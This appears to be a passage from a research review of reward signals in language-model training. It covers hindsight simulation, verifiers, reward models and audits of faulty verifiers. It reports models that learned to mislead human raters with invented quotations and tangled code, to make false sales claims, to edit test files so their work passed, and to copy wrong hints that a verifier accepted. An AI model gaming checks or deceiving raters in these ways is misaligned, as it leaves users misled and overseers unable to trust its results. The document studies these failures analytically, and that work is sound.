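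The study is good evidence that the training changed how the chatbots treated real people. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, because the session took about five minutes and the "outcome" was a line of text about an imaginary purchase. Participants also had no source of information except the chatbot. Real shoppers can often look up a television's resolution, which would make a false claim less effective and less rewarding.

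Liang and colleagues also tested whether the effects carried over to other tasks. HaluEval is a benchmark that asks a model whether a given text contains invented information, so guessing gets about half the answers right. The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy:

| HaluEval task | Before training | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| Dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
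| Summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |

On TrustLLM, a broader benchmark of trustworthiness, the average score for avoiding invented information was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after hindsight training. The model's answers also shifted a little less with the user's stated preferences after hindsight training, and a little more after training on immediate feedback. It is surprising that training on shop conversations affects these tasks at all, but several of the differences are only one or two points, and the researchers give no margins of error.

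*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports further signs that training on immediate feedback makes models indifferent to the truth. It adds new measurements of models that Liang and colleagues had already trained, but does not repeat the training. No independent team appears to have repeated the training yet.

### Raters with only a few minutes

An immediate rating can also be wrong because checking the answer takes longer than the rater has, even when there is no future outcome to wait for. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked.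 They could write and run their own tests.

The researchers trained the story model in two ways, once with a reward model built for the task and once with a general one built from people's preferences between chatbots. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated how raters checked programs. Raters approved the trained models' answers more often, by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The raters' own judgements got worse:

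| Task and training reward | Raters' error rate, before → after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. Raters used their full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so laziness doesn't explain the errors. The trained story model invented more convincing quotations and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that passed the raters' simple tests but was so tangled that its faults were hard to find by reading.

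Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, presented in 2026, and found that the training program had cut the stories to a few hundred tokens. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward models were given none of the story. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to answer correctly, and the reward models could not check its answers against the story, which left little for it to learn except how to sound convincing. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

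Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it may not explain the rest of the original result. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, because hurried human raters can't check long texts either.

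Chandna and colleagues had a small computing budget and did not repeat the human ratings, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming runs. Wen's error rates still describe what happened when people judged those models, but they are poor evidence of what ordinary training does. Together with the shop experiment, the rerun suggests that a judgement made in minutes can be good enough to train on if the judge has the relevant facts, and that a longer wait helps mainly when it supplies facts the judge lacks.

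### When the simulator is wrong

Hindsight simulation supplies those facts by producing them with a model, which could be mistaken. Liang and colleagues argue that such mistakes are harmless in one important respect. They don't depend on the answer being rated, so the policy gains nothing by trying to influence them. But the policy can still influence which of the simulator's mistakes matter. Let û(a) be the simulator's estimate of how well action a turns out, and P(a | y) the probability that the person takes that action after reading answer y. If the rating follows the simulated outcome, the expected reward is

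$$R(y)=\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,\hat u(a)$$

Training raises this by steering people towards the action the simulator rates highest. Suppose that a cheap television breaks down within a year in 40% of homes, but the simulator assumes 10%. If a working television is worth 1 and a broken one −1, the cheap model's true value is 0.2 and its simulated value is 0.8. A sturdier, more expensive model is worth 0.7 in both reality and the simulation. The policy will learn to recommend the cheap model because its simulated value is higher, and it will do so without lying.

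If the simulator misjudges no action by more than ε, the action it prefers can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. The worst case occurs when it overrates the chosen action by ε and underrates the best by ε. In the example, ε is 0.6, so the limit is 1.2, and the customer loses 0.5. Immediate ratings have no such limit, because a persuasive enough answer can make a terrible purchase look excellent. Random errors matter less in either case, since they tend to average out over many examples.

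Hindsight simulation is more likely to fail when the simulator and the policy make the same factual error. If both come from the same language model, and that model wrongly treats a supplement as a cure for insomnia, the policy will recommend the supplement and the simulator will report that the user slept well. The reward then reinforces the mistake, whereas someone who had taken the supplement for a month would judge it better. Hindsight simulation can discourage advice that the simulator would contradict, but it can't give the policy information that the simulator lacks.

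Liang and colleagues tested a version in which Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own training. With PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger Llama-3.1-70B simulated them and −0.71 with immediate feedback, so the weaker simulator kept most of the improvement. This is the best evidence for the claim that a model's own simulator is good enough, but the shop is an easy case. The "outcome" is whether a product has a feature, which is mostly clear from the listing, and the small model's mistakes were probably scattered misreadings. The experiment did not test a simulator that is consistently wrong about how products perform after the sale.

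The reward is also less separate from the answer than the formulas imply. The rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming answer might still get a better rating. In the PPO runs, hindsight affects only the comparisons used to train the reward model. That model then scores new conversations without seeing any outcome, so it has to predict the hindsight judgement, and a policy may learn to exploit the model's errors.

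The simulated customer could be wrong too. To check, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios. The majority preferred the same store as Llama-3.1-70B in all ten, and the model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But even if the true rate of agreement on stores were only 75%, all ten would match about 6% of the time. A majority vote also doesn't show whether the model can imitate unusual customers.

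Later work is more cautious about simulators. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a policy on a learned simulator of how users respond to recommendations. Over ten simulated rounds, this policy earned more reward than the alternatives, but the simulator assigned that reward, so the paper calls it a useful proxy and "not an oracle". *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) compares simulated users with real conversations and uses several simulators built on different language models. This should expose mistakes that only one model makes, but not mistakes that all of them learned from similar training data.

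### Simulating years ahead

The theory in *RLHS* also covers how far ahead a rater needs to see. A lemma states that if the rater sees N steps of the future instead of all of it, the error in comparing two policies is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar r-\underline r)}{1-\gamma}$$

where the bracket is the difference between the highest and lowest possible benefit in one step. If each step is a day and γ is 0.99, 30 days of hindsight could still miss 73% of the largest possible difference, while a year could miss only about 2.5%. A theorem extends this to noisy raters, whose choices come as close as one likes to those of a rater who sees everything, provided that N is large enough.

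Both results assume that the N steps the rater sees are accurate. This assumption fits the 2024 workshop version of *RLHS*, whose theory concerns the benefit of simply delaying human feedback. With a simulator, a longer horizon reduces the error from cutting the future short but adds error from the simulation. If the simulation has a 1% chance each day of permanently diverging from what would really happen, it has a 74% chance of still being accurate after 30 days, but less than a 3% chance after a year. Some divergences won't matter to the user, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Still, the simulator could be nearly worthless over a horizon long enough to make the lemma's error small.

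Liang and colleagues concede that a simple query to a language model may not capture complicated, long-running processes, and propose simulations that adapt to the situation. They also expect the method to improve as AI models get better at predicting the world, whether or not those models are aligned with human interests. Greater accuracy would help, but a simulator that consistently predicts good outcomes, perhaps because its training rewarded pleasing people, would pass that bias on to the policy.

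Two recent methods use real outcomes instead. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents in settings such as a text-based game of household tasks. It rescores a recorded action after adding the game's actual reply to the prompt, for example that the agent has picked up the apple. In *Prospective Hindsight* (2026), the policy predicts whether its own action will succeed, and training reweights attempts according to whether the real outcome was a surprise. That could correct an error that a simulator shares with the policy. But using real outcomes means waiting for them again, and some researchers argue against letting outcomes affect the reward at all. For advice whose effects take years, developers could simulate most outcomes and wait for a small sample of real ones to find out where the simulator is wrong.

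## Training one model on a verifier and a reward model

Most developers use a verifier to score the answers that a program can check and a reward model to score the rest, rather than simulating an answer's consequences or waiting for them. People made the slow judgements beforehand, when they compared the answers that the reward model learned from, so delay doesn't prevent developers from combining the two signals. It is an open question whether one model can learn from both without getting worse at one kind of answer as it gets better at the other.

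Experiments have produced conflicting results on how training a model on everyday requests affects its mathematics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained a small model on everyday requests with a reward model. It became almost as good at mathematics as a model trained on mathematics with a verifier, and much better at conversation. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that a model trained on everyday requests lost about a quarter of its score in mathematics.

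### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Models are usually trained on mathematics with a verifier and on chat with a reward model. If the resulting models differ, either the prompts or the reward could be responsible, so Yin and colleagues varied them separately. Their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Every run used the PPO algorithm to make 15 passes through 5,000 prompts, and took about three hours on eight graphics processors.

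The prompts came from three collections. Math contains competition problems, Web contains questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), and Chat contains ordinary requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A rule checked the final answers to Math problems, and a small language model compared the final answers to Web questions with reference answers. The reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored whole responses to any kind of prompt without access to a reference answer.

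Each run is named for its prompts and then its reward. RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) means that a verifier scored the responses, and RM means that the reward model did. Math-RM used the same problems as Math-RLVR, in the same order, but the reward model scored the solutions. Two runs used half Math and half Chat prompts. In Math+Chat-RM, the reward model scored everything. In Math-RLVR+Chat-RM, the verifier scored the math and the reward model scored the chat.

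| Run | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math-RLVR | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math-RM | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web-RLVR | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web-RM | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Math-RLVR+Chat-RM | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math+Chat-RM | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
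| Chat-RM | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 and AIME test mathematics, and AIME is the much harder of the two. HumanEval tests programming. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model compares each answer with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often the trained model wins. The AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length.

Chat-RM solved only three fewer of the 500 MATH500 problems than Math-RLVR, although just 4.4% of Chat-RM's training prompts were about mathematics or statistics. It scored twice as high as Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval.

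Replacing the verifier with the reward model improved conversation much more on Web prompts than on Math prompts, adding 12.7 points on AlpacaEval compared with 4.4. This may be because correct solutions to a competition problem differ less, in ways that people care about, than correct explanations of an economic idea.

Chat training improved mathematics surprisingly much. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may recognize good reasoning even without the answer. The training probably also brought out abilities that the model already had but rarely used. Before training, a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers hit the length limit, and afterwards at most about 3% did. Math-RLVR gained 24 points on HumanEval from prompts that contained almost no programming. Training on 1,000 chat prompts instead of 5,000 produced about 60% of Chat-RM's gain on MATH500.

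Better formatting explains little of the gain on MATH500. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to about 20%, and correct solutions with a badly formatted answer had been rare from the start. But the benefit was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions. Its MATH500 score began at 43.6 and ended between 42.6 and 47.8, depending on the run. The base model's gain may therefore reflect how easily any kind of training unlocks mathematical ability more than how well chat teaches mathematics.

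The results with a larger base model, Qwen3-8B, were much the same as with the 4B model. Math-RLVR scored 82.4 on MATH500 and 35.6 on AlpacaEval, and Chat-RM scored 81.0 and 63.6.

### How much the verifier added

Chat-RM did well at both, so a developer might ask whether the verifier is worth including. Yin and colleagues compare the two runs on half Math and half Chat prompts. Scoring the mathematics with the verifier instead of the reward model raised MATH500 from 78.6 to 81.0 and AIME from 12.9 to 14.1, but lowered AlpacaEval from 54.0 to 46.5. They conclude that the verifier helps a little on competition mathematics but makes the model somewhat worse at conversation.

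The evidence that the verifier helps with math is shaky. Yin and colleagues trained Math+Chat-RM a second time with a different random seed, the only run they repeated. The other copy scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, which shrinks the verifier's advantage to 0.4 points on MATH500 and eliminates it on AIME. The verifier's disadvantage in conversation is more robust, because the other copy scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval, still 6 points above the run with the verifier.

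Some of the lost conversational quality may come from how the rewards were scaled rather than from the verifier. In the run with both rewards, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale of 0 to 1. They did not need to do this in the run with a single reward model, where the mathematics and chat rewards had the same scale. The divisor acts as a weight, much like the weight on thumbs ratings in a sum. If the reward model's scores for chat answers typically vary by about 4 points, they vary by 0.2 after the division, while a verifier that passes 80% of answers gives rewards with a standard deviation of 0.4. The mathematics rewards would then influence training about twice as strongly as the chat rewards. Training with several divisors would show how much of the loss comes from the size of the divisor.

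DeepSeek's algorithm largely avoids this problem because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group, which gives chat and mathematics a similar influence whatever scale their rewards use. The developer still sets the balance by choosing how many prompts of each kind to include.

### What the conversation scores measure

The scores for conversation depend on which language model does the judging. Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B for the main results and had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge three of the runs again:

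| Benchmark and judge | Chat-RM | Math-RLVR | Web-RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, judged by Qwen2 | 61.2 | 29.9 | 35.1 |
| AlpacaEval, judged by Gemini | 21.9 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by Qwen2 | 79.4 | 64.2 | 65.9 |
| Arena-Hard, judged by Gemini | 40.5 | 32.8 | 32.9 |

Chat-RM won with both judges, but its lead over Math-RLVR on AlpacaEval fell from 31 points with one judge to 13 with the other, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the gaps. Length explains at most part of the judges' preference. Chat-RM's typical answer on AlpacaEval was 729 tokens long, compared with about 440 for the runs trained with a verifier, but it kept a 14-point lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting.

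No judge followed the advice in these answers or found out whether it worked. Flattery can win a comparison, and so can a confident false claim if the judge doesn't notice that it's false. The chatbots in the simulated shop got high immediate ratings while selling people the wrong televisions, and AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard wouldn't reliably detect a model like that. Yin and colleagues didn't measure honesty in conversation or long-run value to users. They also warn that training against a reward model can amplify the biases in the preferences it learned from.

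### When chat training damages mathematics

Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. A verifier scored its answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model called Athene-RM-8B scored its answers to requests people had sent to ChatGPT. They trained it with a version of DPO in which the model keeps writing new answers, and the best and worst become the next training pair.

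Both teams trained models on mathematics and chat separately, together and in sequence. In the row for training on both at once, the figures from Yin and colleagues are for separate rewards. The two studies used different judges for AlpacaEval, so those scores can be compared only within a study.

| Training | MATH500 (Yin) | AlpacaEval (Yin) | MATH500 (Lanchantin) | AlpacaEval (Lanchantin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
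| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 47.4 | 32.0 |
| Mathematics only | 79.8 | 29.9 | 58.7 | 36.2 |
| Chat only | 79.2 | 61.2 | 35.0 | 62.8 |
| Both at once | 81.0 | 46.5 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 83.2 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 78.8 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 80.4 | 52.2 | 54.7 | 71.9 |

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the order of training hardly affected mathematics scores. Their highest MATH500 score came from training on mathematics first, but the models trained in two stages had twice as much training as the others, so this is weak evidence that the order helped. In the Meta experiment, chat training after mathematics erased the model's gain in mathematics and left it 14 points below where it started. Training on both at once kept nearly all of the gain.

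The starting model may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. A base model has a lot of untapped ability, so chat training can raise its mathematics score even while doing some harm. But when Yin and colleagues trained an instruction-following Llama model on chat, its MATH500 score also rose, from 43.6 to 47.2.

Another possibility is *over-optimization*, the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the quality it is meant to measure falls. In the Meta experiment, the chat run made 1,500 updates on 1,000 prompts, while each run by Yin and colleagues made about 240 updates on 5,000. The Meta model's answers also grew longer during chat training, which Lanchantin and colleagues attribute to the reward model's bias towards length. A policy that has learned to write long answers for a reward model might well get worse at mathematics. But the reward models, prompts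 and algorithms also differed between the two set-ups, and neither team varied these one at a time.

In the Meta experiment, training on mathematics as well as chat improved the model's results on conversation. The model trained on both together scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for the model trained on chat alone. Lanchantin and colleagues suspect this is because the conversation benchmarks include questions about mathematics and code, where a correct answer is likely to win.

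Neither experiment had the model write out long reasoning before its answers, as many recent models do. Developers usually train this kind of reasoning with verifiers, but Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested whether it also helps in conversation. Their models wrote a plan before answering a chat request, and a reward model scored only the answer. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this training raised the AlpacaEval score to 58.7, compared with 45.6 for the same training without the plan. Models that other teams had trained to reason about mathematics trailed theirs by 10 to 25 points on average across chat and creative writing, but they also differed in training data and method, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The comparison with and without a plan is better controlled, and it suggests that developers can use a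 reward model to train a technique taken from verifiable tasks.

### What developers do

DeepSeek's published recipe also uses the verifier before the reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a first stage that uses a few thousand examples to teach the model to reason in a readable, conversational way. DeepSeek then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with rewards from rules alone. It used the resulting model to generate solutions, kept the best, added examples of writing and other tasks, and trained on all of these, about 800,000 examples. A second round of reinforcement learning used preference rewards only briefly, at the end.

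*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives a reason for this order. Early in training, the model's reasoning is fragile, and a learned reward could push it in the wrong direction. According to the survey, preference rewards become feasible only once the earlier stages have made reasoning solid. The Meta results suggest that order isn't enough by itself, since training on mathematics and then chat failed. DeepSeek kept the rule-based rewards alongside the preference rewards in the final stage, whereas the Meta model had no verifier during its second stage.

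The helpfulness reward also applied only to the final summary that the user reads, not to the reasoning before it, as besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek‑R1's Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover* explains. This should keep the reward from training the model to make its reasoning sound agreeable. *DeepSeek-R1 (Nature Version)*, a reader's notes on the published paper, reports that the last stage raised AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores the most and changed mathematics and code scores only slightly. That is roughly what one would hope for from using preference rewards briefly while keeping the verifier, but without a longer run for comparison, we can't tell how much the short duration mattered.

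DeepSeek has since dropped the mixed stage. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own field, and combined them through *on-policy distillation*. In this method, the final model writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards those a specialist would give. Developers therefore don't have to decide how to weigh charm against correctness within a single reward. But the final model still has to learn from all the specialists with one set of parameters, so fields can interfere with each other during distillation instead. Any bad habits that a specialist learned from its reward model can also pass to the final model.

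Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used the verifier differently in Kimi K2 (2025). For open-ended requests, the model acted as its own critic, comparing pairs of its answers against written criteria. Moonshot kept the critic accurate by continuing to train it on tasks with checkable answers, so the fast check indirectly influenced answers it couldn't score. This training also addresses a known danger, since the model that Dash and colleagues trained on its own unchecked judgements drifted towards approving almost everything. The hope is that a critic that stays accurate about which solution to a problem is right will also judge essays better, but skill in spotting wrong solutions might not carry over to spotting bad advice.

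### A self-critic that failed as a reward

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give evidence against letting a model judge itself. They focus on agents that make phone calls and handle customer service, which must reach the right result without breaking rules, such as a ban on calling people who have asked not to be contacted. They recommend a reward that combines the outcome with penalties for bad actions that a program can detect. On a benchmark of computer tasks, adding such penalties cut harmful actions from 3.7 to 0.7 per attempt, with no clear change in the success rate, which was very low with or without them.

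Li and Shi then asked whether the model itself, rather than a program, could detect the bad actions. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters in a customer-service simulation, three times under each of three conditions. In one condition, a fixed rule issued the penalties. In another, the same model acted as critic and changed along with the policy. In the third, the critic was a frozen copy of the original model.

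| Source of the penalties | Share of flags that were right | Share of violations caught | Violations per attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 100% | 100% | 0.38 ± 0.44 | 0.33 ± 0.47 |
| Critic that changed with the policy | 94% | 100% | 0.94 ± 0.05 | 0 |
| Frozen critic | 94% | 100% | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0 |

The critic was excellent by ordinary standards, but the model trained on its penalties never learned the task. The frozen critic failed in the same way, so drift can't be the cause. Li and Shi blame the critic's false-positive rate of about 6%, but their figures mean that 6% of its flags were wrong, not that it flagged 6% of acceptable actions. If violations were common, it may have flagged more than 6% of acceptable actions.

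The evidence is weaker than Li and Shi suggest, because the fixed rule probably worked fully in only one of three runs. They call the rule decisive on every run, but a mean success rate of 0.33 with a spread of 0.47 is what three runs give if one succeeds completely and the other two fail completely. The rule's violations also varied widely. A more direct test of their explanation would be to add the same share of random false flags to the fixed rule and see whether it also stopped working.

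In a second experiment, Li and Shi trained a larger model as an airline's customer-service agent. The critic was much better than hand-written rules at predicting which finished attempts had failed, scoring 0.63 against 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they used its judgements as the dense reward during training, the agent's success rate fell from 0.01 to zero over 20 updates, while training on outcomes alone raised it from 0.09 to 0.50. A judge can be useful for sorting finished work and still be a bad target for training, because training pushes the model towards whatever behaviour the judge wrongly rewards.

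These conditions differ from Kimi's in several ways. Kimi K2 is hundreds of times larger than Li and Shi's models. Its critic compares two complete answers, so an error that affects both equally does no harm, whereas Li and Shi's critic in the first experiment penalised single actions. Moonshot also kept training its critic on checkable tasks. Li and Shi's changing critic was updated only because it was the same model as the policy, so it had no comparable correction. Their first experiment also concerned a stage of training at which nearly every attempt failed, so the outcome gave the policy almost nothing to learn from and it had to learn from the penalties. In another experiment in *RLVP*, on mathematical proofs, a model trained on penalties alone learned to avoid mistakes by not attempting anything. The failure of Li and Shi's small, uncorrected critic is therefore a reason for caution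 about self-judgement, but it is weak evidence about whether Moonshot's remedy works.

### Rewarding style only when the answer is correct

When a verifier and a learned judge score the same answer, a gate stops the judge from making up for failure. *Right in the Right Way*, by Damani and colleagues at MIT, compares a gate with a sum. Its learned judge is a *discriminator*, a model trained to tell human work from the policy's work. The policy earns more when the discriminator mistakes its output for a person's. The main method multiplies the two signals:

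$$R(x,y)=\mathbb{1}[y\text{ passes the verifier}]\cdot D(\phi(y),x)$$

Here D is the probability that the discriminator assigns to human authorship, and φ selects the features the discriminator can see, such as the final code without the reasoning. An answer that fails the verifier gets no reward, however human it looks. People supply the slow signal by writing examples before training. During training, the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's latest outputs, so it can adapt to new patterns in them.

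The clearest benefit came in fixing bugs. A model trained with the verifier alone passed more tests but rewrote whole programs, against its instructions. Programmers usually change as little as possible, so the discriminator recognized these rewrites easily. With both signals, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the changes stayed about as small as a person's.

No verifier can check the quality of a story, so a language model's preference took the verifier's place. Training on that preference alone made over half the stories ominous in tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. Training on both the preference and the discriminator raised the rate at which stories beat human-written ones from 2% to 22%. This was slightly lower than with the preference alone, but the stories were much more varied. Both signals are learned judgements, so the result is only weak evidence about verifiers.

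The third task had a deliberately weak verifier. The model had to write a program that used arithmetic to reach a target number, but it could also edit the file that tested the program. When trained on the tests alone, it learned to edit them, and it did so more than 96% of the time even with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training on the product of the two signals reduced this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%.

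A sum of the two signals worked about as well as the product for fixing bugs, but much worse here. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the discriminator gives honest attempts 0.5 and edited tests 0.02, and the model can solve a share p of the problems honestly. The average rewards are:

| | Honest attempt | Edited tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | p + 0.5 | 1.02 |
| Product | 0.5p | 0.02 |

Adding the two scores rewards honesty more than cheating only when p is above 0.52. A model that starts with p at 0.20 gets 0.70 for being honest and 1.02 for cheating, so it learns to cheat before it becomes good enough to get more reward from honesty. Multiplying the scores rewards honesty more whenever p is above 0.04.

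How well the discriminator discourages cheating depends on the examples. An ideal discriminator compares how common a feature is in the examples with how common it is in the policy's output. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples for this task, and 10% of them edited the tests. If half the policy's outputs edit the tests, an ideal discriminator gives those outputs a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and gives honest work 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. If the policy's rate falls to 10%, both kinds of output score 0.5 and the discriminator no longer discourages cheating. In the experiment cheating fell well below 10%, so the ideal case doesn't fully describe what happened, but examples with more cheating would presumably have discouraged it less.

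Resemblance is also a poor measure of quality when the mistake looks normal. Editing a test file is conspicuous, but a small, natural-looking change that passes incomplete tests and fails on an untested input would earn a high reward from both signals. The verifier's scores can't reveal this kind of mistake, so someone has to check some of the accepted answers by other means.

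## Auditing a verifier that makes mistakes

An audit is a slow, trusted check of whether an answer the verifier accepted is correct. For example, an engineer might read the code of a program that passed its tests. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin study how a faulty verifier harms a model and how far audits can undo the harm. They prove that the record of a training run alone isn't enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong. In small experiments, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers was enough to reverse the damage. However, the experiments used immediate, error-free audits, and real ones are often late and sometimes mistaken.

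### Rising reward and falling correctness

Moya and colleagues sort a model's answers into correct answers, rejected answers and *hacks*, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Let p be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and let q be the *hacked share*, the proportion of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability of a correct answer is p(1 − q). Every accepted answer earns 1, so the average reward is p regardless of q.

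Suppose that during training p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and q rises from 0.30 to 0.55:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (the average reward) | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Hacks | 0.15 | 0.385 |
| Correct | 0.35 | 0.315 |

The reward has gone up by 40%, but the model has become slightly worse at the task. Higher acceptance alone would have added 11.5 percentage points of correctness (the rise of 0.2 in p, times an average correct share of 0.575). The shift towards hacks cost 15 points (the rise of 0.25 in q, times an average p of 0.6). In general, correctness falls whenever the second effect is larger:

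$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt}>(1-q)\,\frac{dp}{dt}$$

A growing hacked share doesn't always mean falling correctness. If q had risen only to 0.45, correctness would have gone up to 0.385.

The effect was much stronger when Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair, so the answer had twelve digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also included a hint, which was a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so copying it earned the full reward. Over 20 rounds of training, acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%.

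The model had learned this trick from earlier training on examples that included copied hints, and 39% of its answers were already hacks when reinforcement learning began. So the experiment shows how strongly training can amplify an error, but not how often such errors arise.

### Why hacks gain on correct answers

The verifier gives the same reward for a hack as for a correct answer, so the reward alone doesn't determine which will become more common during training. Moya and colleagues identify two factors that influence this.

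The first, *hack bias*, comes from the hacks the model already writes. Training reinforces accepted answers, so hacks contribute to the update in proportion to their share of those answers. Hack bias never pushes the model away from hacks, and other things being equal, it gets stronger as their share grows.

The second is *leakage* from correct answers to hacks. Training moves the model away from rejected answers and towards correct ones, and the same change may favour hacks even more. For example, if rejected solutions are short, correct ones longer and hacks the longest, a model that learns to write more will move towards correct answers and then towards hacks. If rejected solutions are the longest and correct ones the shortest, learning to be brief works against hacks, and leakage is negative.

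To put this in symbols, let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which a change of the model's parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$\underbrace{(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)}_{\text{leakage}}+\underbrace{q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}}>0$$

Moya and colleagues tested this on a *contextual bandit*, a simplified task in which the policy picks one answer from a fixed list and is rewarded immediately. They gave each answer numerical features. On one feature, hacks averaged 1 and correct answers −1, and the researchers varied the average for rejected answers. With q starting at 0.3, the values at the start of training were:

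| Rejected answers' average | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| −0.5 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 0.5 | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose throughout |

The three runs started with the same acceptance and the same hacked share, so a developer couldn't have predicted the outcome from those two numbers alone. The outcome also depends on the starting hacked share, q. With leakage at −1, the sum is positive when q is above 0.25. Correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1 and fell throughout when it started at 0.5.

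The condition applies only at one moment, because the directions change as the model does. It also relies on three assumptions:

- The verifier stays fixed. If developers add tests during a run, p and q change without any change in the model.
- The verifier never rejects a correct answer. A real one might reject a right answer in an unusual format. Reducing hacks might then not increase correctness, because training could also be driving out correct answers that the verifier rejects.
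- Training follows the exact gradient in tiny steps. Real training takes larger steps and estimates the gradient from samples. The language model was trained in this way and still showed the predicted pattern, but the proofs don't cover it.

### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove three limits on what anyone can guarantee when looking for hacks in the record of a training run. They assume the record is complete, with every prompt, answer and verdict and all the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients.

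Suppose a model learns to write programs that round prices to whole euros, and no test includes a price ending in exactly 50 cents. Some programs round 50 cents up and others round it down, and all pass. The customer might need 50 cents rounded up, need it rounded down, or accept either.

Now run the same training in each world, with the same random numbers. The model gets the same first prompt and writes the same program. The verifier runs the same tests and returns the same verdict, since the tests don't depend on what the customer needs. The update is therefore the same, and so is the model that answers the next prompt. Repeating this argument step by step shows that the three records are identical, however long the run. Three limits follow:

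1. **Detection.** An alarm based on the record goes off in all three worlds or in none. If it goes off, it is false in the third world, which has no hacks. If it doesn't, it misses the hacks in the other two.
2. **Identification.** Suppose the developer knows that there are hacks, which excludes the third world. Any method still has to label a given program the same way in the first two worlds, and in one of them the label is wrong. No method can guarantee to do better than a coin toss.
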